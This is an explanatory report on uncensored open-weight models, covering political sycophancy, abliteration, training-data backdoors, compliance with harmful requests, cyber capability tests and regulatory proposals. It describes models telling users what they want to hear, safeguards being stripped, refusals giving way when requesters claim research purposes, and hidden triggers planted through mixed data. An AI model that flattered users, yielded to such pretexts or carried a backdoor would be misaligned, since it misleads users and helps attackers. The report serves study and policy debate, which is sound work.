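A home model can still adapt its politics to the user, because it can infer their views from the conversation itself. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking a question. On abortion, GPT tended to agree with whoever was asking, while Grok did so only with conservatives. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave everyone the same position.

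Google's Gemma would not take a position on abortion for any user. But like every other system, it adapted its opinion of pineapple on pizza to the user, so it can tell people what they want to hear. Gemma is an open-weight model, and people have already made uncensored copies of it. If an uncensored copy does take a position on abortion, it may echo the user's own politics rather than reveal an opinion that the refusal had hidden. Nobody seems to have tested this.

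Timoneda's results also show how easily a company can change this behaviour. Grok 3 adapted to both liberals and conservatives on abortion, while the newer Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives. A downloaded model would at least behave the same way from one month to the next.

There is little reason to expect that removing refusals will reduce flattery. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes experiments that raised or lowered flattery inside models. Raising it barely changed how often they refused harmful requests, and lowering it did not consistently make them refuse more, so the two behaviours seem largely separate. Removing refusals might even make flattery worse, because the abliterated models in Ko's study said yes more readily, and those in Fafuła's expressed less doubt.

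Ordinary open-weight models have this problem too. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested whether users' arguments could change models' answers to questions about safety. Five of the seven open models gave up a correct answer more easily than they accepted a valid correction, and newer versions were often easier to sway than older ones. A user who is wrong about something important may therefore talk a model they run at home into agreeing.

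The best evidence that removing refusals can reduce a hidden distortion comes from criminal law. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, a 2026 study of court work, found that a model sometimes left crucial details of an offence out of its summaries without refusing the task, so a lawyer who relied on the summary might not notice the omission. After abliteration, the share of summaries flagged as sanitised fell from 12.3% to 3.7%. But the edited model also scored 7.1 points lower on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions.

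### Trusting whoever altered the copy

The person who altered an uncensored model may be an anonymous member of a sharing site, and users can't easily tell whether that person did more than remove refusals. Retraining can also add a political slant, a preference for certain products, or a behaviour that appears only in particular conversations.

This last kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a certain word or situation appears, so a user can ask it hundreds of ordinary questions without finding anything wrong. An unmodified model could also have a backdoor, but only if the original developer, or someone who tampered with its training data, put it there. A well-known company usually has more to lose if a backdoor is discovered than someone who publishes a model anonymously.

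Inspecting the training data may not reveal a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that a set of altered examples could have little effect alone but create a backdoor when combined with clean examples for contrast. In one harmless demonstration, a model learned to answer in German only when a message contained a particular name, though none of its training examples contained any German. Somebody who checked each set of examples separately, or trained a model only on the suspicious ones, could wrongly conclude that the data was safe.

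Clarke and colleagues showed that such behaviour is possible in small models they trained themselves. They did not look for it in the uncensored models that people download, and how common it is there remains unknown. Users can lower the risk by choosing an altered copy from a named group that publishes its training examples, as Nous does, or by using the original developer's weights. The original weights are the better choice for users who want protection from hidden prompts and advertising more than they want fewer refusals.

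### The trial that would settle the question

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to a commercial or an uncensored model and measured how far each model steered them. The experiments above test parts of this question, and Velez and colleagues' platform shows how researchers could test all of it.

Researchers could take one capable open-weight model and make an abliterated copy. Half of the participants would use the original and half the copy. Within each half, the researchers would control some people's system prompt, as a company does, and let the others read and change theirs. All four groups would use the same app, so that differences in speed or design would not affect the results. A fifth group would use a leading commercial chatbot as sold by its company.

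If people who controlled their own prompts were harder to steer, with or without refusals, the benefit would come from local use. If people with the abliterated copy held more accurate beliefs than those with the original, some of the benefit would come from removing the refusals. The researchers could also tell a random half of the participants that their model was "uncensored", whether or not it was, to test whether the word makes people trust answers they would otherwise check.

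The trial would have to measure factual beliefs, real purchases, and opinions on subjects that people bring to chatbots. Asking people whether they felt manipulated would not be enough, since so few of the book buyers noticed what was happening.

The experiment would also need to be large. With about 2,600 people completing the final survey, Velez and colleagues could reliably detect an effect of about 0.05 standard deviations, and the difference between two versions of the same model may be smaller than that. The researchers would also have to decide whether they could responsibly give thousands of people two months of access to a model that seldom refuses requests. A separate filter could block the most dangerous requests without changing political answers, but every group would need the same filter to keep the comparison fair.

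## What harm models that do not refuse add

Uncensored models carry out most of the dangerous requests that researchers give them. There is much less evidence that people have used them to do harm they couldn't have done without them. Concern has grown in 2026 mainly because the open-weight models that people alter have become much better at skilled work such as hacking.

### How many uncensored models there are

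10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other people made 8,164 compressed copies to run on home computers, an average of 2.4 per model. Three accounts made 52% of the copies.

An uncensored model is very hard to withdraw because, even if Hugging Face deletes the original, people can still download copies from other accounts and sites. One of those three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, but 10a Labs reports that other copies still circulate. In October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered Chinese model whose maker had marketed it for cyberattacks. A month later, Stokel-Walker found others on the site with similar descriptions (*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, 2026).

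People published about 89 original uncensored models a month until November 2025, when Weidmann's abliteration software came into use. In the following months, they published about 338 a month.

Some other counts are larger because they use looser definitions. Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each), but this figure includes repackaged copies, and "roleplay" was one of the search terms. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 models. About three quarters of these were compressed copies, and the total also includes base models that never had refusals to remove, as well as R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, so most of the models counted were not built for crime.

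Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because one person may download the same model many times. Sokhansanj tracked 43 million downloads across the 8,608 repositories, while one ordinary Qwen model had 38 million.

### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 (25%) as malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, because people could use them for good or bad purposes. It had no category for harmless applications, so even a program for summarising documents counts as ambiguous.

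An AI classifier sorted the projects in a single pass. 10a Labs did not compare the classifier's decisions with human ones, so its error rate is unknown.

Lin and colleagues found malicious applications to be far less common in a smaller search. Two security professionals read 229 GitHub applications and judged that most had benign purposes. They classed only 14 (6%) as malicious, all for erotic role-play or adult storytelling, not hacking. The two studies seem to use different definitions of "malicious", and 10a Labs searched later, after many more applications had appeared.

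Neither percentage measures harm. A page on GitHub shows that somebody wrote a program, but not that anybody used it or that it worked. Users can give stars to projects they like, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or roughly seven each. But a public search misses private programs, which serious criminals would presumably prefer.

### How often the models comply

Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to 84 models they had identified as uncensored and 22 they had identified as censored. The third test in the table, from Tech Against Terrorism, covered 27 models, including two uncensored versions that other people had made and shared. Its director, Adam Hadley, described the results in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point.

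| Test | Compliance, uncensored models | Compliance, ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | 80.0% | 19.2% |
| Lin and colleagues | 69.3% | 23.1% |
| CTC Sentinel | 89% and 100% | not reported separately |

Uncensored models clearly comply far more often with unsafe requests, though it is less clear what counts as unsafe. Some of Sokhansanj's requests tested Chinese rules on subjects such as social stability, so a few of the "unsafe" answers may be ones that critics of censorship want. Lin and colleagues' harm categories include adult content and tailored financial advice.

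These debatable requests don't explain the whole difference. In Sokhansanj's test, compliance with requests for harmful instructions, a category that includes fraud, rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. Lin and colleagues found that uncensored models complied with requests about malware 89% of the time, and censored models 30%.

But a model can comply without giving useful help. Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance, and neither study tested whether the instructions would work. Lin and colleagues had two language models rate how harmful the answers were on a five-point scale. Uncensored models scored above 4, compared with about 2 for the others. A language model may give a high score to an answer that an expert would recognise as wrong.

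The terrorism test also shows how often ordinary refusals fail. Across all 27 models, about a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return, and only 57% were full refusals. When the testers gave research rather than an intention to cause harm as the reason for the same request, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two thirds of requests on some less obvious parts of terrorist planning. Removing refusals therefore makes the most difference on topics such as explosives, where the original models usually refused.

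This pilot tested 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list. The testers asked each question once and did not follow up, so Hadley regards the figures as lower bounds.

### The safety gap

The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study of 21 leading open-weight models, all of which could be altered to bypass their safeguards. How much this matters depends on what a model can do once it no longer refuses.

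Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call the difference in dangerous ability with and without safeguards the "safety gap". The direct way to measure it would be to ask a model for dangerous help and have experts check the answers. Publishing that test could itself be dangerous, so the researchers used a substitute:

Dangerous ability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests complied with

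Safety gap = dangerous ability without safeguards − dangerous ability with safeguards

The knowledge questions are harmless multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and hacking. In biology, the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, answered about 55% correctly, and the largest, with 405 billion, about 85%. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

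Suppose the smallest and largest models both go from 5% compliance to 95%. The small model's safety gap is then 0.55 × (0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.50, and the large model's is 0.85 × (0.95 − 0.05), or about 0.77. The real compliance rates varied between models, but the measured gap grew with size in both model families the researchers tested.

With safeguards, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 regardless of size. A developer who tested only the version it planned to release would therefore have missed that the danger grew with model size. Removing the safeguards hardly changed the models' knowledge.

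Sokhansanj, by contrast, found no clear relationship between a model's size and how often it complied after being altered. The two findings are compatible, because a small uncensored model can comply as often as a large one but contain much less knowledge.

The safety gap is only a rough estimate. A model that guesses on a four-option test gets a quarter of the answers right, which makes small models look more capable than they are. A high score also doesn't mean that a model can guide someone through a difficult task. Both model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, are now old. The calculation also assumes that users ask the original model directly. If they could get past its refusals by inventing a research project, altering the model would add less risk than the gap suggests.

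### Marginal risk when information is easy to find

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do, so it depends on the alternatives available to them. One alternative is the unaltered version of the same model, which may also comply with harmful requests.

Suppose a thief asks how pickpockets distract people. Travel guides and police leaflets already describe the usual tricks, and most commercial chatbots would probably explain them too, so an uncensored model would save the thief only a few minutes. If most requests in a compliance test were like this one, a model could comply with all of them and add almost no harm.

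Dangerous information is not always easy to find. Tech Against Terrorism compared the answers of 27 models with web search results, using a program to search for each request and gather what a competent person could have found in a similar time. According to CTC Sentinel, 15 of the models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Nine gave technically accurate material that somebody could act on.

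This is good evidence against the claim that everything a model can say can already be found with a search. It is weaker evidence about uncensored models in particular, because 25 of the 27 models still had their refusals. The 15 also include any model that gave even one such answer.

A criminal who can easily write one fraudulent email may lack the time to write thousands. A model can write them, adapt each one to its victim and answer the replies. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers in the Waterloo study, worries about this scale. An ordinary chatbot might help with the first few emails before its company noticed and closed the account, but an uncensored copy on the criminal's own computer could continue indefinitely.

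### Marginal risk when a hacker needs skilled help

Breaking into a company's network takes many steps, and someone who can do a few of them may not be able to do the rest. In July 2026, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published an assessment of how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out such an attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

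Testers gave Kimi K3 initial access to a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

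The simulated network was deliberately vulnerable, and nobody was defending it. In a separate set of 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved a full exploit, meaning an attack that makes the target run the attacker's code. The leading American models did so in 20 of them, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

An expert might gain only speed from a model that does not refuse. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models. A beginner could gain much more, because the model might carry out steps the beginner cannot.

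Much of this risk may come from releasing the weights rather than from removing refusals. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits in the official tests, so an uncensored copy might add little to what the original would already do. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with more protection. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor its work. Anyone who runs the weights privately can leave out the screening and monitoring, so the refusals trained into the model matter more.

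Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. As Stokel-Walker reported, the model wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. With its restrictions removed, it complied with every request in a separate set of harmful ones. Removing this model's refusals therefore gives attackers help from a system that can write working exploits, although most of its attempts fail.

Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites Anthropic's reports on criminals and spies who used the company's commercial model to run much of their hacking operations. The model's refusals failed to stop them, but Anthropic could still see what they were doing. Saxe worries that attackers could now do the same work on private computers, where no AI company can observe them.

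### Marginal risk when the user is in crisis

Someone who is thinking about suicide or attacking others may already have all the information they need, but the model's response could still affect whether they act. That response is best compared with what a friend, a crisis line or an ordinary chatbot would say.

Ordinary chatbots do not reliably protect people. SOFX's *Eight of ten AI chatbots assisted teen users planning violent attacks* describes an investigation by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which researchers posed as teenagers. Anthropic's Claude was the only chatbot that reliably discouraged violence, but it refused to assist in just 68% of its responses, and Snapchat's My AI refused 54% of the time. NPR notes that some parents have accused chatbots of encouraging their children to harm themselves.

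These failures reduce the risk that an uncensored model adds, but such a model may lose even this partial protection. If it runs on the user's own computer, no company can notice a worrying conversation or check the user's age. Hadley, like Hunter, worries that a model may encourage a user, for instance by removing a doubt or taking a violent plan seriously.

None of the compliance tests above followed a distressed person through a long conversation, so they can't measure this risk. Some people might also benefit from a private model, because they may tell it things they would never tell a company and because a stock refusal can feel like rejection. Lin and colleagues found 237 models whose descriptions mention self-harm or mental health, but the count doesn't show whether the models comfort people or encourage self-harm.

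Hartford's comparison of a model to a knife is least convincing here, because a crisis may badly impair an adult's judgement, and children also use family computers.

### Evidence of actual harm

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant, and links them to more than 70 deaths. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools. CTC Sentinel does not report how many involved uncensored models. The death count includes people whom the attackers might have killed without AI. In one case cited by SOFX, Finnish court records show that a 16-year-old used ChatGPT to research a stabbing.

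The clearest evidence of harm from uncensored models concerns sexual role-play. Lin and colleagues traced Muah.AI, a service with more than 14,000 active users, to two Dolphin models that it had renamed. Journalists had reported that the service contained role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. Muah.AI had rules against these prompts and began to remove them, but some users got around the rules.

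The evidence about other crimes is thinner. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found only 32 that concerned uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and the rest shared advice on building them. The listings show that some criminals are interested, but they don't identify any victims. NPR reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing, which is worrying but is not evidence of an attack.

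The best-documented serious harms mostly involve commercial models, partly because far more people use them and partly because companies keep records that they can examine or give to the police. When people run a model on their own computers, the AI company has no records, and court cases appear months or years after the events. But police who seize a suspect's computer can often find the software on it. If uncensored models had played a part in many attacks, more cases would probably be known.

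### Legitimate uses

Lin and colleagues recorded what the makers of uncensored models say their models are for. Of the 11,598 models, 3,446 had descriptions that mentioned erotic role-play, 2,369 adult storytelling, and only 413 offensive cybersecurity, which includes the testing that companies pay for. The researchers list all of these as malicious functions, along with medical advice and anatomy, which appeared in 390 descriptions.

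Fiction is probably the easiest use of uncensored models to defend. A novel with a cruel narrator or explicit sex between adults is legal in many countries, and a model that helps write it adds little or no harm. Weidmann told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals just turns a model into "an answering machine", which is a fair description for most fiction.

Security testers also have a strong case for access to models that do not refuse. Z.ai argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and free-software maintainers, as well as to the customers of a few large companies. When OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, the site used open-weight models to help defend itself.

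Commercial companies offer some professionals an alternative to models that do not refuse. OpenAI has made its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber model more permissive. But OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A team building a program to detect scams or hate speech may want thousands of examples, which an ordinary model will often refuse to write. Safety researchers need altered models too. Dombrowski and colleagues had to remove safeguards to measure the safety gap, so a ban on every altered model would also make the danger harder to study.

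On medical and legal questions, professionals who can check the answer have more to gain from an uncensored model than patients who can't. A nurse may need a direct answer about a dangerous dose, and a defence lawyer needs a summary that doesn't leave out the violent details. In the criminal court study, abliteration reduced such omissions but also somewhat lowered accuracy, and a confident wrong answer about medicine can do more damage than a refusal.

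### Do determined offenders have other means?

Defenders of uncensored models often argue that determined criminals will get help anyway, and they are partly right. Offenders can lie to a commercial chatbot about their reasons, as the terrorism test showed, and some have used commercial models in serious attacks. Those with enough skill can also alter an open-weight model themselves.

Many offenders are not determined enough to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals removing safeguards themselves is different from a popular site offering the finished models to everyone. There is some evidence that convenience matters. 10a Labs found that programmers created about 30 applications a month with uncensored models in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began when the models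 became easier to install, before the surge in the number of models. Most of these programmers were probably not criminals, but criminals also prefer tools that are easy to use.

Hadley makes a similar point about terrorism. He largely agrees with researchers who expect AI to make terrorists more efficient rather than transform what they can do, and who note that terrorists usually prefer cheap, simple and familiar technology. But he thinks an uncensored model on a private computer fits that description very well.

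The argument about other means was also easier to make when open-weight models were weak. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best ones performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

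Individual releases show the same trend. News coverage compared GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, with the newest American models, but the official tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Two months later, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks of safety work. The company then published them under a licence that lets anyone alter the model.

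If this pace continues, a capability that companies now restrict with refusals and account checks could be available without those restrictions in about half a year. An offender can still try to trick a commercial model, which will usually be more capable, but the company may notice and cut off their access. Uncensored models remove that risk, an advantage that grows as the models become more capable.

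The most capable open-weight models are still too large to run on most home computers. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, while 41% of the uncensored models and copies that 10a Labs found have between 3 and 8 billion. A group with money can get around this by renting powerful computers. Somebody could also run a large uncensored model and sell access to customers, who would need no special equipment.

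Better models also help people defend computer systems. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the most advanced closed models to find and fix flaws may keep an advantage over attackers using open-weight models. But a fix doesn't protect a system until someone installs it, and the small, weakly defended businesses that Kimi K3 could attack in the July tests are often the slowest to install fixes.

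## Ways to reduce hidden bias while keeping refusals

Refusing to explain how to make a bomb and slanting an answer about the death penalty are separate behaviours, so a company could in principle correct the slant and keep the refusal. The main proposals differ over who should correct the slant. Companies could disclose more, governments could demand neutrality, or users could take more control of a model's instructions. Anyone can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, so these models also need a different safeguard. Some researchers want to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training text.

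### Telling users why a model refuses

The Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law, company policy, government request or informal government pressure has caused a refusal or influenced an answer. The notice should name the country and the restriction. Someone in Brisbane who asks for a rude limerick about the king of Thailand might then learn that the model is applying a Thai law, and could reasonably object that the law doesn't apply in Australia.

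This idea comes from social media. The Board had urged Meta to tell people when it removed their posts because of a government request. Meta adopted the advice in 2024 and published evidence that users received the notices. Meta, Google and X also publish some information about the requests they get from governments. The Board wants AI companies to publish this information too, for every stage of a model's life, including training, along with a policy on demands that conflict with human rights law. A government could try to change a model's answers by asking for different training text, and a report that covered only blocked answers would leave out such a request.

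A refusal is harder to trace than a deleted post, though. A platform that deletes a post normally has a record of the rule or request behind it. When a model refuses because of something it learned in training, there may be no record, and the company may not know the cause. Asking the model doesn't help, since models generate plausible but invented reasons. Notices are therefore most practical when a separate filter blocks the request, because the filter can record which rule it applied. Anthropic did something similar when it replaced Fable 5's hidden limit with a visible transfer to another model. A company has to find learned refusals by testing before it can explain them, so the Board asks for human rights checks throughout development.

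Publishing a model's behaviour rules and system prompt lets outsiders compare the rules with what the model does. If the published list were complete, ordinary users could check whether a rule stated in a model's response, such as Claude Sonnet 4's supposed ban on attacking any political figure, really exists.

xAI's promise to publish Grok's system prompts did not prevent the bad instructions of July 2025, but access to the prompts let reporters measure how they had changed Grok's answers.

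No one seems to have tested whether any of these measures makes a chatbot less biased. Meta's evidence shows that its notices arrived, but not that governments asked for fewer removals. Notices also may not protect the person reading the answer, since a warning and labels made little difference in the e-book experiment. Disclosure is probably more useful to journalists, researchers and competitors, who can put pressure on the company.

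Publishing a model's rules also doesn't reveal bias that nobody wrote into them, such as a habit of using Beijing's phrases about Taiwan, picked up from web text. A summary of the training text might reveal this bias, but the leading developers had published none by March 2026.

### The 2025 order on federal purchasing

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It bars federal agencies from buying models that, in the order's words, "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). A vendor may still build in an ideological judgement if the user asks for it or can readily see it. Agencies may apply the order's principles differently for national security uses (PolicyRisk, 2025).

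In guidance issued that December, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and to collect basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Agencies can also ask about system prompts and tests for bias. In practice, the order is partly a disclosure rule, but vendors disclose to the government and not necessarily to the public.

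The order takes a side on what counts as bias by listing critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism as objectionable ideas. Three advocacy groups that object to this list still accept that the government may generally choose which views it endorses through its purchases (*Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's In the Matter of the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement (2026)*).

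The order has had little visible effect on the chatbots the public uses. In the Washington Post's 2026 test, most models still gave left-leaning answers far more often than right-leaning ones. A company can also sell the government a specially configured version and leave its public product unchanged.

### The FTC's case against undisclosed steering

The Federal Trade Commission's proposal of July 2026 would reach much further, since it covers companies that market AI to anyone. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply an existing law, section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The argument runs as follows:

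1. AI companies tell customers, directly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer that technology and resources allow.
2. Customers reasonably believe this, and more than 90% of them accept answers without checking.
3. A company that deliberately designs a model to give worse answers, in service of a goal it hasn't disclosed, is misleading these customers.
4. The difference matters to customers, so the practice is deceptive whatever the company's motive.
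5. A company can avoid liability by disclosing the goal, but the disclosure must be prominent and persistent. A line in the terms of service isn't enough.
6. Obeying a state law is no excuse for deception, and a state law that requires deception gives way to federal law.

The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions. The FTC exempts ordinary errors, limits that companies impose for cybersecurity, and refusals to produce speech that the US Constitution doesn't protect, so many safety refusals would still be allowed. But a violent scene in a novel is usually protected speech, so a company whose model refuses to write one would have to rely on having disclosed the refusal or on customers expecting it.

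Kevin Moriarty, who advised a previous head of the FTC, points out that the legal theory concerns what companies claim about their models, not what the models write. He explains in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) that a company could make its chatbot as "woke" as it liked if it didn't claim otherwise. By the same reasoning, Nous could go on offering Arete, its model with openly "Western" values.

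Moriarty also thinks the theory could apply to practices the FTC doesn't emphasise. People might reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest and not an advertiser's. This may be the most useful application of the proposal, because hidden sales instructions had a large effect in the e-book experiment and an investigator could find out whether they existed without deciding any political question.

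The first two steps of the argument are its weakest. Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, objects that customers don't take advertising slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" literally. He adds in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that the 90% figure is evidence that people rely on the answers, but not evidence of how they expect a model to be trained. They may well expect a company to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone, and the FTC itself concedes that models often pursue several goals at once. Sayyed wants surveys or other evidence about particular companies' claims before the FTC concludes that customers have been misled.

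There is also a precedent against inferring too much from what a seller leaves unsaid. In a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the Commission rejected its own staff's argument that selling a product implies a basic level of safety. Moriarty recounts that the Commission feared treating pure omissions as deceptive would expand the concept of deception almost without limit.

### Who would judge accuracy?

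Critics from across the political spectrum object that the FTC would have to decide which answers are true. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) compare the policy to an agency announcing that newspapers promise the truth, then requiring any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They argue that such a rule for newspapers would plainly violate the First Amendment, and that AI companies' choices deserve similar protection. They also warn that a future Commission could use the same power over answers about climate science or vaccines.

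The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees with the FTC that a patchwork of state AI laws is a problem. But in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer oppose what they call "algorithmic speech policing". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, shares the FTC's concern about state laws but questions the authority it invokes. Neither group normally defends strict AI regulation or progressive ideas about bias, so their objections are hard to attribute to support for the views the FTC dislikes.

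A related objection is that no neutral model exists to serve as the standard. The law firm ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All of them named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but one chose Albert Einstein where the others chose Henry Ford. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that none of the lists is wrong and that accuracy takes deliberate training. A developer who trains a model to stop flattering people, for instance, overrides some users' preferences to make its answers more accurate.

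This objection is right about base models but less convincing as a defence of secret instructions to mislead. Even without a theory of perfect neutrality, Grok's instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of misinformation plainly conflicts with xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The FTC quotes that description among its examples of marketing, according to PPC Land (2026).

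However, the FTC's examples of ideological steering all involve progressive aims, which Sayyed considers selective. He argues that an undisclosed safety refusal also denies users what they asked for, so the law should treat both cases alike unless there is evidence that customers expect one and not the other. He also notes that the FTC's central evidence that companies plan to distort facts is one news story about an employee's remarks.

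The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect, as Arnold & Porter suggest. That reply works better for a narrow version of the proposal than for the current one. Sayyed would limit enforcement to matters an investigator can verify, such as whether a model consulted the sources the company named or avoided data the company promised not to use. A company that published one system prompt and secretly ran another could then be liable, and the FTC would not have to decide whether the model's answer about abortion was fair.

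Requiring disclosure also raises a free-speech problem. Berin Szóka of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, argues that the government can't force companies to label themselves as partisan. Sayyed sees less difficulty with requiring a factual description of what a system does, but agrees that the FTC can't make a company adopt the government's disputed account of the company's motives. Requiring a company to state that "this model has instructions to avoid opinions on abortion" would be safer than requiring it to state that "this model puts ideology before accuracy".

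The proposal is also part of a dispute over state laws. A second executive order, from December 2025, told the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules that make companies alter truthful answers. The FTC's main target is Colorado's law on automated decisions, such as those about jobs and housing. The state rewrote the law in May 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The ACLU (2026) calls the proposal a "thinly veiled" attempt to displace such laws. Sayyed and Moriarty both think there is little real conflict, because a company can follow the state law and tell its customers that it does.

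The public had until 31 July 2026 to comment. The FTC does not appear to have adopted, revised or withdrawn the proposal since then. A policy statement would not be binding law, and the law firm BCLP calls it the agency's least binding tool. The lack of a final text leaves companies uncertain, which worries the EFF. Officials can use a vague threat of enforcement to press companies informally for answers they prefer. The FTC admits that the line between bias and acceptable design may be hard to draw.

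Even a perfectly enforced rule would leave most of the bias found so far in place. The FTC is concerned with intentional steering, so its theory would be difficult to apply to a left lean that came from web text, or to refusals to criticise Xi Jinping that no company seems to have planned.

### Giving users more control

Users can correct some bias if companies let them change more settings. Google's API, for example, lets developers loosen filters for categories such as harassment and sexual content, but keeps protection against child abuse material fixed. A translator of crime novels could use a setting like this without also getting help with a cyberattack. However, changing the filters may not affect refusals that the model learned in training.

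Instructions can reduce some of the bias that filters can't. Telling models to be neutral reduced the slant that American voters saw, and a similar instruction roughly halved one Qwen model's preference for China. A chatbot could let users choose instructions such as "give the main arguments on each side" or "tell me where experts agree". These settings would be more useful than a political slider from left to right, which would mainly help people get the answers they already like.

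An unmodified open-weight model gives users more control because they can replace the whole system prompt and still keep the refusals learned in training. Ko's four-sentence prompt about Taiwan shows how strongly a new prompt can change the answers, though Ko tested it only on an edited model. Changing the prompt also helps only people who already know what needs correcting.

Comparing several models is easier. This works well for refusals, because a refusal is obvious and another model may answer the question. It is less useful for slant, because a user who sees three models make the same argument about the death penalty may take their agreement as evidence that the argument is right.

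Security researchers and other professionals need settings that would also help criminals. Companies can give them wider access after checking who they are, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for some of their strongest models in computer security. Checking is better than taking the user's word, because models in the terrorism test became much more compliant when the testers claimed to be doing research.

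Verified access keeps refusals in place for users who haven't been approved, and a company can withdraw it from someone who abuses it. It is difficult to judge how well this works without figures on who applies, who gets turned away and how often approved users still meet refusals. Applicants also give up their anonymity, and the company can keep a record of their work, both of which matter to critics of commercial models. Adjustable filters are a better remedy for novelists, who may not qualify for verified access.

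Developers of open-weight models can't check each user, but they can delay publishing the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses and improves the safeguards before publishing the weights. The developer can't recall the model after that. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, it restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

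### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of open models

Developers can try to make refusals harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues warn that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards. At most, these defences make removal slow and expensive. Developers can also filter dangerous information out of the training data. If a model never learned how to make a biological weapon, removing its refusals exposes much less.

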